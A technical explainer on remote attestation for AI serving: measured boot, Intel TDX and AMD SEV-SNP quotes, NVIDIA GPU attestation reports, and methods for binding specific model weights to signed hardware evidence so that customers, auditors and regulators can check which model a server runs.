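# Attesting which model weights a machine runs: trusted execution environments, measured boot and the limits for large sharded models

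## How a machine proves what software it started

In remote attestation, a computer produces signed evidence about the software it has started, which someone elsewhere can check. The signing key sits inside hardware, where the computer's owner cannot reach it, so editing a log file is not enough to misreport the software. The technique is about two decades older than the current demand for it in artificial intelligence. A network operator can use it to turn away an infected laptop. People who buy, audit or regulate AI want it for the narrower purpose of finding out which model a server is running.

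A customer might pay a hosting company for access to a named open model, one whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training sets and that make one model behave differently from another. The company could save money by running a smaller model, or the right model with its weights rounded to fewer bits. A handful of replies to the customer's prompts may not reveal either substitution. The customer therefore wants a statement about the server that neither the company nor anyone there with an administrator's password can fake.

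Other people want much the same statement but distrust different parties. A laboratory that serves its secret weights from rented hardware distrusts the hardware's owner, and wants proof about the machine before it hands over a decryption key. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, RFC 9334), the Internet Engineering Task Force's general account of attestation, describes a similar case, in which a manufacturer releases a machine-learning model only to a customer's device that has passed attestation. An auditor distrusts the developer, who might deploy a different model from the one the auditor tested. A regulator may distrust both developer and operator, and may never see the weights. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) is designed for checks by customers and regulators, and cites the EU's AI Act as a reason why developers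 may have to prove things about models they want to keep confidential. Whoever relies on attestation must trust the company that made the processor.

### Hashing each stage before it runs

The proof relies mainly on two cryptographic tools, hash functions and digital signatures. A hash function H turns a file of any size into a short digest of fixed length, which is 48 bytes for the SHA-384 function that Intel uses. Changing one bit of the file produces a very different digest, and nobody knows how to find two files with the same SHA-384 digest. A digital signature, made with a private key, lets anyone with the matching public key confirm who signed a message and that nobody has altered it since.

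A program can't be trusted to report its own hash, because a dishonest one could hash an honest copy of itself and sign that. Measured boot therefore has each stage of start-up hash the next one before running it. Firmware in read-only memory starts first, reads the bootloader from disk, records its hash and only then passes control to it. The bootloader does the same for the kernel (the core of the operating system), also hashing the command line that sets the kernel's options and the small initial file system it starts from. The kernel can do the same for applications. Each recorded hash, called a measurement, is kept where later software cannot overwrite it. Nothing hashes the first stage, so the manufacturer has to vouch for it. Birkholz and colleagues call a component in that position a "root of trust".

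The place where the digests go is a register with one unusual property. Software cannot write a value of its choice into it. Software can only extend it, by the rule

new = H(old || digest)

where || means joining two strings of bytes end to end. The register starts at zero when the machine starts. After three stages with digests b (bootloader), k (kernel) and c (configuration), it holds H(H(H(0 || b) || k) || c).

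A toy example replaces the hash with the rule new = (7 × old + digest) mod 97 and uses the digests 12, 30 and 5. The register starts at 0 and goes to 12, then 17, then 27. If the kernel is recorded before the bootloader, the first two digests swap and the register goes to 30, then 28, then 7. The final value depends on the order as well as the contents, which matters because software that runs earlier can tamper with software that runs later.

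Suppose the hosting company starts a doctored kernel with digest 31. The approved bootloader records that digest before the kernel runs, so the register holds 18 instead of 17. Under the toy rule, the company can still make the register finish at 27 by having the doctored kernel extend it with 95 instead of 5, since 7 × 18 + 95 = 221, which leaves 27 when divided by 97. SHA-384 has no known shortcut for finding such an input, so an attacker would have to try on the order of 2^384 inputs. The doctored kernel's entry therefore stays in the register until the next restart.

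The doctored kernel can still add false entries after its own. For instance, it can extend the register with the digest of an innocent configuration file and then load a different file. The checker can therefore trust the digests only up to the first piece of software it doesn't recognise. To find that point, it needs the individual digests, which the register has compressed into one value, so the machine sends a log of them alongside the register. The log needs no protection because the checker applies the rule to each entry in turn and sees whether the result matches the signed value.

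### Recording, blocking and isolating

Many people confuse secure boot with measured boot. Secure boot checks each stage against a list of approved signing keys and refuses to run a stage that fails, which protects the machine but gives a remote party nothing to inspect. Measured boot runs whatever it finds and keeps a record. The two work well together, and some systems add a blocking step to measured boot. In AMD's design, whoever launches a virtual machine may supply the expected digest of its initial contents. Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation*, the documentation of a product for running containers in protected machines, describes using this option to stop the boot if the digest that the processor computes over the kernel, initial file system and command line differs from the expected one.

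A small chip called a Trusted Platform Module, or TPM, traditionally stores the registers and signs their values on request. The TPM takes no measurements itself; as Birkholz and colleagues point out, other components have to send it the digests. It also does not protect the software whose digests it holds, so a hosting company with administrator rights could boot an approved system, obtain a valid signature from the TPM, and then alter the program in memory.

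A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to close that gap. It is an area that the processor isolates, so the machine's owner and operating system should be unable to read or alter the code and data inside. Early TEEs, such as Intel's SGX, protect a process. SGX puts a single program, or part of one, into an "enclave" and measures the program's image as it loads. Laminator, an earlier system for attesting machine-learning work, ran whole jobs inside such an enclave. Chantasantitam and colleagues conclude that this can't be done at a reasonable speed for large language models, which need graphics processors and often more data than the enclave's memory can hold.

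A confidential virtual machine is a whole virtual machine that runs inside a TEE. Intel's version is TDX (Trust Domain Extensions) and AMD's is SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging). It can run an ordinary operating system and ordinary model-serving software with little or no change. The hypervisor, the program that divides a physical machine among virtual ones, still starts and stops the virtual machine but should no longer be able to see into it. But the trusted computing base, meaning all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for the signed evidence to be trustworthy, now includes an entire operating system. Chantasantitam and colleagues also set aside side channels (leaks through timing and similar traces) and physical tampering, which is a large assumption when the adversary owns the building that houses the machine.

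### What the signed statement contains

Intel calls the signed statement a quote, and AMD calls it an attestation report; this section uses "quote" for both. Four groups of fields in a quote matter for model weights.

| Field | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP | Who fills it, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch measurement | MRTD, 48 bytes | MEASUREMENT, 48 bytes | The TDX module or AMD's firmware, before the virtual machine runs |
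| Runtime registers | RTMR0 to RTMR3, 48 bytes each | None; a virtual TPM takes their place | Software inside the virtual machine, while it runs |
| Host-supplied data | MRCONFIGID and related fields | HOST_DATA, 32 bytes | The host, at launch |
| Report data | REPORTDATA, 64 bytes | REPORT_DATA, 64 bytes | Software inside the virtual machine, at each request |

The launch measurement covers the initial contents of the virtual machine's memory. Intel (2025) describes the procedure in the base specification for its TDX module, the software that sits between the hypervisor and the virtual machine. The hypervisor adds memory pages one at a time, and the module adds each page's address to a running SHA-384 digest. For pages whose contents matter, the hypervisor also has the module hash the contents in 256-byte chunks. A final command completes the digest, after which the hypervisor can't add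 pages this way. AMD's firmware works similarly, with separate commands to begin the launch, insert and hash data, and finish the launch. The hypervisor can run the machine only after the last command. In both designs, the untrusted hypervisor assembles the virtual machine, which is acceptable because any tampering would show up in the digest.

Runtime registers record what happens next. TDX has four, which Intel modelled on TPM registers. They start at zero, and software inside the virtual machine extends them by the rule above. IETF's *TDX EAT profile* (2024), a draft format for passing these values around, gives each register its own field. The hardware doesn't define what each register records, so conventions differ. According to enclaive's *Attestation Report* page, the virtual firmware puts configuration data into RTMR0, and the kernel, its boot parameters and the initial file system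 into RTMR1. Phala's *Attestation fields*, from another vendor, lists the kernel command line and initial file system under RTMR2, and reserves RTMR3 for the application, including a hash of its container configuration. A checker must know which convention the software follows to interpret the registers.

SEV-SNP has no such registers. AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) lists every field of the report, and the only measurement of the guest's contents is the one from launch. Designers instead use a virtual TPM, a program that imitates the chip. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) describes placing it inside the virtual machine at the most privileged of AMD's four levels, where the guest operating system cannot interfere with it. AMD's signature doesn't cover the virtual TPM's registers, but a hash of the virtual TPM's public key in the report data can link them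 to the signed report. The firmware will not label a report with a higher privilege level than the requesting software has, which stops an ordinary program in the guest from posing as the virtual TPM.

Fields that the host fills are useful even though the host is the party under suspicion, because the host has to commit to a value at launch and can't change it afterwards. Imamura gives the example of Confidential Containers, which runs packaged applications inside a confidential virtual machine. The host fills this field with the hash of a policy that names the permitted containers. A policy engine inside the machine, itself part of the launch measurement, compares the policy it receives with that hash and launches only what the policy allows. The checker then compares the hash in the quote with the hash of the policy it expected, so it can detect whether the host supplied a different one.

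According to AMD's specification, a valid signature proves that the 64 bytes of report data came from the guest that the report describes. The guest's software can put anything in those bytes, so they are trustworthy only if the launch measurement matches a program known to put only accurate values there. AMD also lets the host request a report about a guest, but the firmware then fills the report data with zeros and marks the report as host-requested, so the host cannot use this route to insert its own value.

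A matching launch measurement can also mislead a checker that ignores the guest policy in AMD's report. One bit of that policy allows debugging, and when it is set, a firmware command can decrypt the guest's memory even if the virtual machine started with the right software.

### Who vouches for what

Birkholz and colleagues divide the work among five main roles. The attester, which in the opening case is the hosting company's confidential virtual machine, produces the evidence. The relying party has a decision to make; here, the customer must decide whether to send prompts and pay the bill. The verifier checks the quote's signature and compares its measurements with expected values. An endorser, normally the chip manufacturer, vouches for the hardware, typically with a certificate for a key that exists only inside the chip. A reference value provider supplies the expected measurements.

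One organisation can hold several roles, so the customer should check which ones the hosting company holds. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the background-check model, the customer receives the quote and forwards it to a verifier that the customer chooses or runs. In the passport model, the machine obtains a signed verdict from a verifier and shows it to each customer. The passport model is simpler for customers, who need to trust only the verifier's key. But if the hosting company operates the verifier, customers must again rely on the company's word about what software the machine started.

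Reference values raise a similar difficulty, because a digest is useful only to someone who knows what it is a digest of. If the software is open source and its build is reproducible, anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets the same bytes, so a verifier can work out the expected measurement independently. Without reproducibility, even a different timestamp in the compiled file gives two honest builds completely different digests. Imamura adds that a published binary serves nearly as well, since the verifier can hash it directly. With closed software, the verifier has only the developer's list of digests, and can confirm that the machine runs something on the list but not what that software does. This is almost no help to the auditor and the regulator, who distrust the developer.

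Birkholz and colleagues allow the comparison to use a set of acceptable values, or a range, instead of a single value. Verifiers need this flexibility in practice because each firmware or kernel update changes the digest.

### One exchange, step by step

Intel's *Infrastructure setup* guide mentions several events that can trigger a quote, including the virtual machine's start-up and a request from outside. The customer wants a quote made in response to an outside request that includes a random number. On a TDX machine, the process works as follows.

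1. The customer's software picks a long random number, the challenge (or nonce), and sends it to the server.
2. A program inside the virtual machine hashes the challenge together with its own public key for TLS, the protocol behind secure web connections. It places the result in report data. Edgeless Systems describes this same combination for its AMD-based product.
3. The program asks the TDX module for a report. The module gathers the launch measurement, the runtime registers, the host-supplied fields and the report data, and the processor seals them with a secret key that never leaves it. Only software on the same physical machine can have that seal checked.
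4. The host carries the report to a quoting enclave, a small Intel SGX program. The enclave has the processor check the seal and then signs the contents with a key that outsiders can verify through a chain of certificates ending at Intel. (Some newer platforms use a special virtual machine and a security engine on the chip for this.) The signed result is the quote.
5. The server returns the quote, the log of digests and the certificates.
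6. The verifier checks the certificates and the signature, recomputes the hash of challenge and TLS key, compares the launch measurement with its reference value, and replays the log against the runtime registers.
7. If everything matches, the customer's software opens a TLS connection, confirms that the server holds the key from step 2, and sends the first prompt.

On AMD hardware, steps 3 and 4 are a single step. The firmware signs the report itself, normally with a key specific to the chip, and that key's certificate chains through an intermediate certificate to AMD's root certificate.

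The challenge prevents replay. Without it, a hosting company could run the approved software for an hour, save the quote, and show it to customers for the rest of the year. Since nobody could have predicted the challenge, a quote that contains it must date from after the customer sent it. Birkholz and colleagues observe that many TEEs have no clock of their own, so a timestamp in place of the challenge would have to rely on the host's clock. The TLS key connects the quote to the machine the customer is communicating with.

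The challenge shows that the signature is recent, but the measurements it covers may be much older. A digest recorded at start-up stays in its register for as long as the machine runs, which could be months. The machine's state can also change immediately after it produces the quote. Moreover, only the party that chose the challenge can use it to confirm that the quote is recent. Chantasantitam and colleagues want regulators to be able to check evidence without taking part in the exchange, so in their design another party requests the quote and passes it on. A regulator who reads it later can confirm the signature but has to rely on that party for the date.

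If all of this works, the customer knows which firmware the virtual machine started with and, if the runtime registers check out, which kernel and perhaps which serving program. But the customer paid for a particular set of weights. The serving program reads those from disk once the operating system is up and copies them into the memory of a graphics processor, a separate device with its own report. The launch measurement doesn't cover them, because it is final before the virtual machine executes its first instruction. Two machines started from the same image will therefore have identical launch measurements even if one loads the model the customer ordered and the other loads a cheaper one. In principle the hypervisor could put the weights into the initial memory image so that they were measured too, but TDX hashes memory in 256-byte chunks, and 100 gigabytes of weights would come to about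 390 million of them.

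## What a graphics processor reports about itself

The signed report from an NVIDIA graphics processor (GPU) identifies the chip, its firmware and its security settings, but not which model the GPU is running, even though the weights are in its memory. The customer still needs the report, because a confidential virtual machine that sends its weights to an unknown device loses control of them.

NVIDIA introduced a confidential computing mode with the H100, a Hopper-generation chip, and kept it in the Blackwell generation. In both generations, the mode requires a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* page advertises similar protection for racks of 72 GPUs in the Rubin generation.

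### How the GPU joins the virtual machine

By default, a confidential virtual machine treats a GPU as part of the untrusted host. The host's administrator can replace the GPU's firmware, read its control registers and record the traffic on PCIe, the bus between it and the main processor. In *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) at IBM Research and Ohio State University worked out how NVIDIA tries to prevent this on the H100. They had to infer much of it from outside the company.

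During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into each GPU's fuses. When the GPU starts, it boots through a series of small processors on the chip, and each stage of firmware must carry NVIDIA's signature before it can run. The GPU also records measurements as it boots. NVIDIA's kernel driver, which runs in the virtual machine, carries some of the firmware images and passes them to the GPU, which checks their signatures.

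The driver and the GPU then open a session using SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), an industry standard for authenticating hardware and agreeing on keys with it. NVIDIA's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which lets two parties agree on a shared secret that someone recording the bus can't work out. Both sides derive all their working keys from that secret. Gu and colleagues list 44 of these keys for an H100: six protect traffic with the processor that manages the GPU, six protect traffic with a security processor called SEC2, and 32 belong to the eight copy engines that move bulk data.

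A firewall stops the host from directly reading or writing most of the GPU's memory, perhaps 90% of it, which is called the compute protected region. It also hides most control registers. To see how many stayed visible, Gu and colleagues wrote a program that read an H100's whole 16-megabyte register window four bytes at a time, as a hostile host might. In ordinary mode, 7.94% of the roughly 4.2 million reads returned a non-zero value. In confidential mode, only 1,042 reads did, about 0.02%. The researchers found no public documentation of what those remaining registers do and asked NVIDIA to explain them.

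The host can't reach the protected region, and the GPU can't reach the virtual machine's private memory. Data therefore crosses through a staging buffer (NVIDIA's name is "bounce buffer"), a stretch of ordinary memory that the virtual machine, the GPU and the host can all read. By NVIDIA's account, a block of weights would travel as follows:

1. The serving program reads the block from disk into the virtual machine's private memory.
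2. NVIDIA's software encrypts the block with a session key, adds an authentication tag and places the result in the staging buffer.
3. A copy engine on the GPU fetches the block, checks the tag and decrypts the block into the protected region.

Each side keeps its own count of messages and uses it in the encryption, so the GPU rejects a block that the host has altered or sent twice. The extra work slows the transfer.

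The authentication tag shows only that the block came unaltered from software that holds the session key. A serving program that loads the cheaper model therefore gets valid tags on every block of that model.

### What the report contains

The GPU signs its report with an attestation key, which it derives by mixing its fused secret with measurements of its firmware. The identity key certifies the attestation key, and a chain of five certificates links the attestation key to NVIDIA's root certificate. The verifier receives some of these certificates through the driver, which could be malicious, so it replaces the root certificate with its own copy and checks with an online NVIDIA service whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the others.

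The body of the report has 64 measurement records. A separate block gives the driver version and the version of the VBIOS, the start-up firmware stored in flash memory on the card. The verifier uses these versions to download two reference integrity manifests, which are signed files of acceptable hashes. NVIDIA issues one for each driver release and one for each VBIOS release. The verifier checks the manifests' signatures, confirms that they don't both cover the same record, and compares the measurements with the listed values.

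| Subject | What the GPU supplies | How the verifier checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A signature that leads back to the fused key | Certificate chain and revocation service |
| VBIOS | Version and hashes | VBIOS manifest |
| "Driver" | Version, and hashes of firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU | Driver manifest |
| Mode and configuration | Measurements of fuses and selected registers | Manifests, and a debug status in the result |
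| Freshness | The challenge, signed with the rest | Comparison with the challenge sent |

The mode matters because NVIDIA also provides a development setting that keeps the encryption but re-enables the performance counters, which could reveal what a program is doing. NVIDIA (2025) states in the release notes for its trusted computing software that a GPU in that setting fails attestation.

The word "driver" in the table is misleading. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user reports that the check against the driver manifest still passed after they loaded a modified kernel driver. The reply was that the GPU measures the firmware that the driver loads onto it, and that NVIDIA's attestation "does not check the kernel driver directly". Because the driver negotiates the session keys, this is a serious gap if nothing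 else covers it. The user correctly concluded that the evidence from the CPU has to cover the driver.

The manifests also give their entries generic numbered names, so an outsider can confirm that a record matches but can't tell what it measures. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* page lists a known fault in which GPU attestation may fail with a mismatch at index 9, and a customer can't tell from that number which component to suspect.

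In the terminology of Birkholz and colleagues, NVIDIA is both the endorser and the reference value provider. Many customers also use it as the verifier, through its Remote Attestation Service. Intel, which has its own attestation service, offers a local verifier for GPU reports as an alternative (Intel, 2026), but that verifier still gets its manifests and certificate status from NVIDIA.

### No record of the weights

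The measured items that NVIDIA describes do not include the contents of GPU memory. The forum reply lists the VBIOS, the fuses and the driver-loaded firmware. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, a reference for the results that a verifier returns, has fields for versions, manifest matches and the challenge. Intel prints a sample result for two Blackwell GPUs, with the hardware model, debug status, driver version and certificate checks for each. The sample has no field for an AI model or a program. It shows a SHA-256 digest beside each GPU's name, but in the token format that the sample follows, a digest in that position covers the GPU's list of claims, not its memory.

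NVIDIA deliberately measures only selected registers and leaves out video memory. Hashing every register and all of video memory would give a fuller picture of the GPU's state, but it would mean processing an enormous amount of data and producing a reference value for each legitimate state.

The manifests are further evidence that the measurements don't cover the model weights. Everyone who runs a given driver and VBIOS compares their GPU's measurements against the same two manifests, whatever model they serve. If one of the listed measurements changed with the weights, the check would fail for almost everybody. A few records contain security events and policy settings whose values can't be listed in a manifest in advance, and NVIDIA doesn't describe those as covering the workload either.

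In the start-up sequence that Nertney and Mandakolathur give, attestation is step 6 and programs cannot run on the GPU until step 7, so the GPU signs its first report before any model is in its memory. The virtual machine can request another report later, and NVIDIA recommends regular attestation, but a later report measures the same kinds of thing. Anyone with a confidential GPU could test this by requesting a report, loading a different model, requesting a second report and comparing the 64 records.

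NVIDIA's documents don't support the claim in Phala's *Secure, Privacy & Verifiable LLMs with GPU TEEs is Alive on OpenRouter!* (2025) that the GPU's report includes hashes of the loaded model code or of the CUDA kernels. (CUDA is NVIDIA's platform for general computing on GPUs, and a CUDA kernel is a program that runs on one.) Gu and colleagues explain that the CUDA driver copies kernel code into GPU memory when an application starts, much as it copies weights, and by then the first report already exists. Phala may have been thinking of the firmware, which is also a program on the GPU but is the same for every customer on that release.

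Fortanix's *AI Attestation* page makes a more defensible claim, that attestation can prove which model is serving a request because the "workload measurement" includes the weights. Such a measurement would have to come from the CPU side, where it's possible but not automatic. The launch measurement leaves out the weights, so the claim is true only if measured software in the deployment hashes the weights or checks them against a measured value. A customer should ask which field of the quote contains the hash and which program put it there.

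NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* page lists threats that confidential computing does not protect against, including a malicious guest image supplied by the model provider and vulnerable inference code. The first is the threat that concerns an auditor. If the developer has built an image that loads a different model from the one the auditor tested, a genuine GPU with sound firmware will still run it and produce a report that passes every check.

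### Joining the GPU's report to the CPU's quote

The customer now has two signed statements, one traceable to Intel or AMD and the other to NVIDIA. A verifier such as Intel's service can combine them. A client program in the virtual machine collects a TDX quote and a report from each GPU, with up to eight GPU reports in one request. Intel's service checks the quote itself and forwards the GPU reports to NVIDIA's service, which returns a signed verdict. Intel's service then embeds that verdict in a single token with one section for the CPU and one for the GPUs. Intel calls this composite attestation and prefers it to checking the GPU alone, because the GPU relies on the confidential virtual machine to manage what it receives.

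A token can combine two valid statements that describe different systems. Suppose the hosting company has a confidential virtual machine attached to an ordinary GPU on one server, and a confidential GPU on another server. It could pass the customer's challenge to both the virtual machine and the confidential GPU. Both signatures would be valid and recent, but the weights would sit unprotected in the ordinary GPU, which neither statement covers.

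Software inside the virtual machine has to rule that out. The kernel driver opens the SPDM session with the GPU that is actually attached and fetches the report over that session. A verification program checks the report before marking the GPU as ready, and the driver accepts no work for the GPU until then. If the CPU quote covers both the driver and the verification program, the customer can infer that the GPU in use passed the check, because the virtual machine started with approved software and that software refuses to use a GPU that fails. The customer can infer this without seeing the GPU's report, but seeing it lets them apply their own rules, such as a minimum firmware version.

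A designer can make the link explicit by having the program in the virtual machine hash the GPU's report together with the challenge and its TLS key, and put the result in report data. Intel's or AMD's signature then covers that particular GPU report. The link still depends on the launch measurement, because a dishonest program could insert the hash of a report from elsewhere. Relayed and forged evidence of this kind is a practical danger.

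The CPU's launch measurement can't contain a cryptographic reference to the GPU's attested state, because that measurement is final before the driver contacts the GPU. Report data or a runtime register can hold such a reference if software inside the trusted execution environment puts it there. Fortanix, however, describes the CPU's measurement as already containing one. Intel says its client collects the CPU and GPU evidence independently.

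Newer hardware should move part of this job out of the driver. Under the TDISP standard, a trusted component on the CPU side (for Intel, the TDX module) checks the device's identity and measurements and passes the evidence to the virtual machine, which decides whether to admit the device. An admitted GPU can then read the virtual machine's private memory directly over an encrypted PCIe link, without a staging buffer. Support is arriving slowly. Gu and colleagues note that NVIDIA's version 590 driver still used staging buffers on Hopper and Blackwell, and that the Linux kernel gained its first support for link encryption and device authentication in February 2026.

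### What outsiders can check for themselves

Confidence in all this depends on how much of NVIDIA's design outsiders can inspect. The kernel driver is the only open-source part of the system, so Gu and colleagues added monitoring code to it and logged what passed between the virtual machine and an H100. They filled the gaps using patents, talks and forum posts. They identified six paths by which data travels and examined whether a hostile host could read or alter the data on each.

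| Path | Protected | Exposed to the host |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU's management processor | Contents of commands and replies | Queue pointers and headers |
| Small memory transfers through that processor | Contents | Timing that hints at the size of a transfer |
| Reports of memory faults | Contents | A pointer that moves when a fault occurs |
| Memory shared between CPU and GPU | Most commands and queues | Set-up queue pointers and completion signals |
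| Erasing memory before reuse | Commands signed, so the host can't alter them | The commands themselves, and completion signals |
| CUDA programs and their data | Unknown | Unknown |

The most worrying confirmed finding is that the queue pointers on the command path are exposed. The researchers decoded 1,588 types of command and found that the host could easily locate the queues, because the table of their addresses begins with its own address. A host that changed the pointers could make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder commands, but couldn't write new ones. The researchers class this as a possible partial loss of integrity. They don't demonstrate an attack that changes a model's output or swaps its weights. They reported their findings to NVIDIA.

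The last row matters most here, since weights take the CUDA path. The CUDA software in the virtual machine is closed-source, and its work can't be observed from the kernel driver. Gu and colleagues substituted a modified encryption library to see which session keys the software fetched, and found the copy engines' keys among them. They call their account of how weights then reach the protected region "reasoned speculation". It agrees with NVIDIA's description and is probably right, but no outsider has confirmed it by observation, the way Gu and colleagues confirmed other paths.

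The researchers could not settle some questions, including which processor generates the attestation report. NVIDIA's patents name SEC2, while a company presentation suggests a different one. The researchers note that this makes no difference to a user, who has to trust both. In the slides for their 2026 conference talk, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, they conclude that the mode "secures bulk data, but not always the context around it".

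A verifier that accepts an NVIDIA report is trusting firmware it can identify by hash but can't read. It must also trust the closed CUDA software without reading it, but the CPU side has to measure that software because it runs in the virtual machine.

### Whether the GPU encrypts its memory

Gu and colleagues find that once the weights are in an H100, only the firewall protects them, and the GPU's memory is unencrypted. That memory, called HBM, sits inside the same package as the processor, and NVIDIA's threat model excludes an attacker who opens the package and probes the wiring. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, agree about the H100 but write that its Blackwell successor, the B100, introduces HBM encryption.

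They are probably mistaken about that. They ran their GPU tests on an H100 because, they explain, no cloud provider offered a B100 in confidential mode at the time. Nertney and Mandakolathur, writing for NVIDIA after Blackwell's release, list encryption of NVLink (the connection between GPUs) and support for TDISP among Blackwell's additions, but don't mention HBM. Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs models in confidential hardware, says that HBM is not encrypted and that encryption covers the CPU's memory, the PCIe link and, from Blackwell on, NVLink.

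The confusion may come from a different Blackwell product. NVIDIA's release notes describe encrypted traffic between the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell and its external video memory, where an attacker could reach the wiring more easily. The same notes also cover the B200, the data-centre chip with HBM, but don't mention such encryption for it.

Whether a graphics processor encrypts its memory matters to a laboratory that wants to keep its weights secret from whoever owns the building. Encryption doesn't help a customer find out which weights are running, because it doesn't produce a hash of the memory's contents.

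### Other accelerators

Many large models run on chips other than NVIDIA's, including AMD's GPUs, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Apple's own processors. In 2025, Chrapek and colleagues wrote that NVIDIA's was the only accelerator TEE entering large-scale use. Researchers had designed others, and Gu and colleagues cite work on Graphcore's IPU and on neural processing units. The servers in Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, use Apple chips and sign measurements of their software. A user's device sends data only to servers whose software appears in a public log.

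Vendors' plans change quickly, so a customer whose model runs on one of these chips should ask what that chip can sign today. Comparable evidence would require a key unique to the chip, a signed report of its firmware and settings, reference values that outsiders can obtain, and a protected link to the confidential virtual machine. Without these, the CPU quote can still cover the software that sends weights to the accelerator, but the customer must rely on the operator's word for the accelerator's identity and firmware.

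## Ways to tie model weights to a signed quote

Neither the CPU's launch measurement nor the GPU's report covers the weights, so designers have software check the weights and have the hardware measure that software. If a customer knows from the quote that a machine started a particular program, and from the source code that the program will serve only one approved set of weights, the customer can infer which weights the machine is serving. The signature covers only the program, so this inference depends on the program being correct.

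Tinfoil applies this principle in its model-hosting service by attesting both an expected hash and the code that checks data against it. The expected hash is a weight commitment, a published hash that identifies one exact set of weight files. Software can compare the weights with the commitment and stop if they don't match, which resembles secure boot. Alternatively, it can hash whatever it loads and report the digest for the customer to compare with the commitment, which resembles measured boot.

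Publishers can also sign their model files, but this is different from attesting which weights a machine runs. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to check these signatures on the open models they download, because testing a model's behaviour can't establish which file it is. The check helps the company that downloads the model, but its customers have only its word that the check took place. The check also covers a single moment, and Tinfoil points out that a malicious hypervisor can change the disk's contents afterwards.

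A signature helps the remote customer if measured software inside the TEE verifies it on the copy the server is about to use. It still identifies the weights less precisely than a hash, because any file the publisher has ever signed will pass, including older versions of the model.

### Weights built into the measured image

The most direct method puts the weights among the things that the hardware measures at launch.

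1. The developer builds one image that contains the operating system, the serving program and the weights.
2. The hypervisor loads the image into the virtual machine's memory, and Intel's TDX module or AMD's firmware hashes it.
3. The verifier builds the same image independently, works out the expected launch measurement and compares it with the quote.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes something close to this for a public agency that scores grant applications with a language model. The measurement covers the serving program, the weights "or a verifiable pointer to sealed weights", the scoring rubric and the prompt template. An outside verifier compares the measurement with a manifest of approved hashes, which the agency signed and placed in a public log when it adopted the policy. The log prevents the agency from later changing the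 approved configuration without anyone noticing.

This method requires the least trust in the virtual machine's software, because the processor maker's code hashes the weights before that software runs. The customer still has to trust the serving program to use those weights.

This method is realistic only for a very small model, such as the 549-megabyte Gemma 3 270M, because the weights must all fit in the virtual machine's initial memory and TDX hashes them in small chunks. COCOON's *GPU Confidential Computing*, the documentation of a project that runs AI models on GPUs inside TDX virtual machines, states that models are too large to include in TDX measurements. Maintenance is also a nuisance because one digest covers everything. A kernel patch changes the reference value for every model, and a company with twenty models needs twenty complete images. Tinfoil gives a similar reason for keeping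 weights out of its image.

The grant proposal's "pointer" avoids the problem by measuring a short hash instead of the weights, but software must then compare the weights with that hash.

Weights "in the image" can also mean weights in a container image. In the Confidential Containers scheme that Imamura describes, the digest of a container image fixes any weights inside it. But the launch measurement covers the software that checks the digest, not the weights, so the customer again relies on that software.

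### Hashing the weights as they load

A second method leaves the weights on an ordinary disk and has a measured program hash them.

1. The virtual machine starts a serving program that the launch measurement or a runtime register covers.
2. The program reads the weight files into protected memory and hashes them.
3. It places the digest in report data along with the customer's challenge, or extends a runtime register with it.
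4. The verifier confirms that the measurements belong to the expected program, and then compares the digest with the weight commitment.

Imamura, of the confidential-computing company Acompany, describes this arrangement for secret weights behind an open-source server. The verifier can read the server's code, and believes the digest because it trusts the code that computed it. Imamura hasn't built this version, only a prototype that checks a Python script inside an Intel SGX enclave.

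Chantasantitam and colleagues built a system on Intel TDX with an H100 that can produce a quote for a single answer. The program hashes the prompt, the model, the response and the tokenizer (the component that converts text into numbers for the model), then puts these hashes in the report data with the GPU's attestation token and the challenge. Report data has room for only one SHA-384 digest, so a program with several digests to report would normally hash the whole list, put that hash in the field and send the list separately, as Imamura's prototype does.

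A quote for each answer gives the customer more than a quote at start-up, because it ties a particular answer to particular weights. But it adds a lot of overhead if every answer needs a new hardware signature. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, reduce this overhead with a program that hashes the weights once at start-up. The program also creates a signing key inside the TEE, obtains one hardware attestation for it, and uses the key to sign every later statement. Each statement about an answer refers to the hash from start-up. The customer must now also trust that the key has stayed inside the TEE and that the weights in memory haven't changed since the program hashed them.

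A runtime register has an advantage over report data because it keeps its old entries until the machine restarts. If the program records one model at start-up and another at noon, both digests remain in the log. The program chooses new report data for each request, so an attacker who has taken over the program can supply any digest. Even with a register, that attacker can load another model without recording it.

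The method fails if the program hashes one set of bytes and uses another. Suppose it hashes a file on disk, then reads the file again to load the model. The host controls the disk, so it can supply the approved weights for the first read and the cheaper model's weights for the second. The quote would then contain a correct digest of weights that the server never used. To prevent this, the program has to load the weights into protected memory before hashing them, and then use that same copy. Duddu and He do this for data that fits in memory, and check larger data against the digest each time the program reads it.

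Chantasantitam and colleagues have another solution for training data that is too large to hold in memory. The program hashes each record d as it reads it, together with the record's position, and multiplies the results in a large finite field:

product = h(d₁ || 1) × h(d₂ || 2) × … × h(dₙ || n)

Multiplication gives the same product in any order, which suits training programs that read records at random. The position numbers expose a host that swaps two records. One could treat blocks of weights the same way, but the researchers didn't need to because their largest test model was 15 gigabytes and the virtual machine had 128. The drawback is that the product is complete only after the last read, so a mismatch is detected only after the program has used the bad data.

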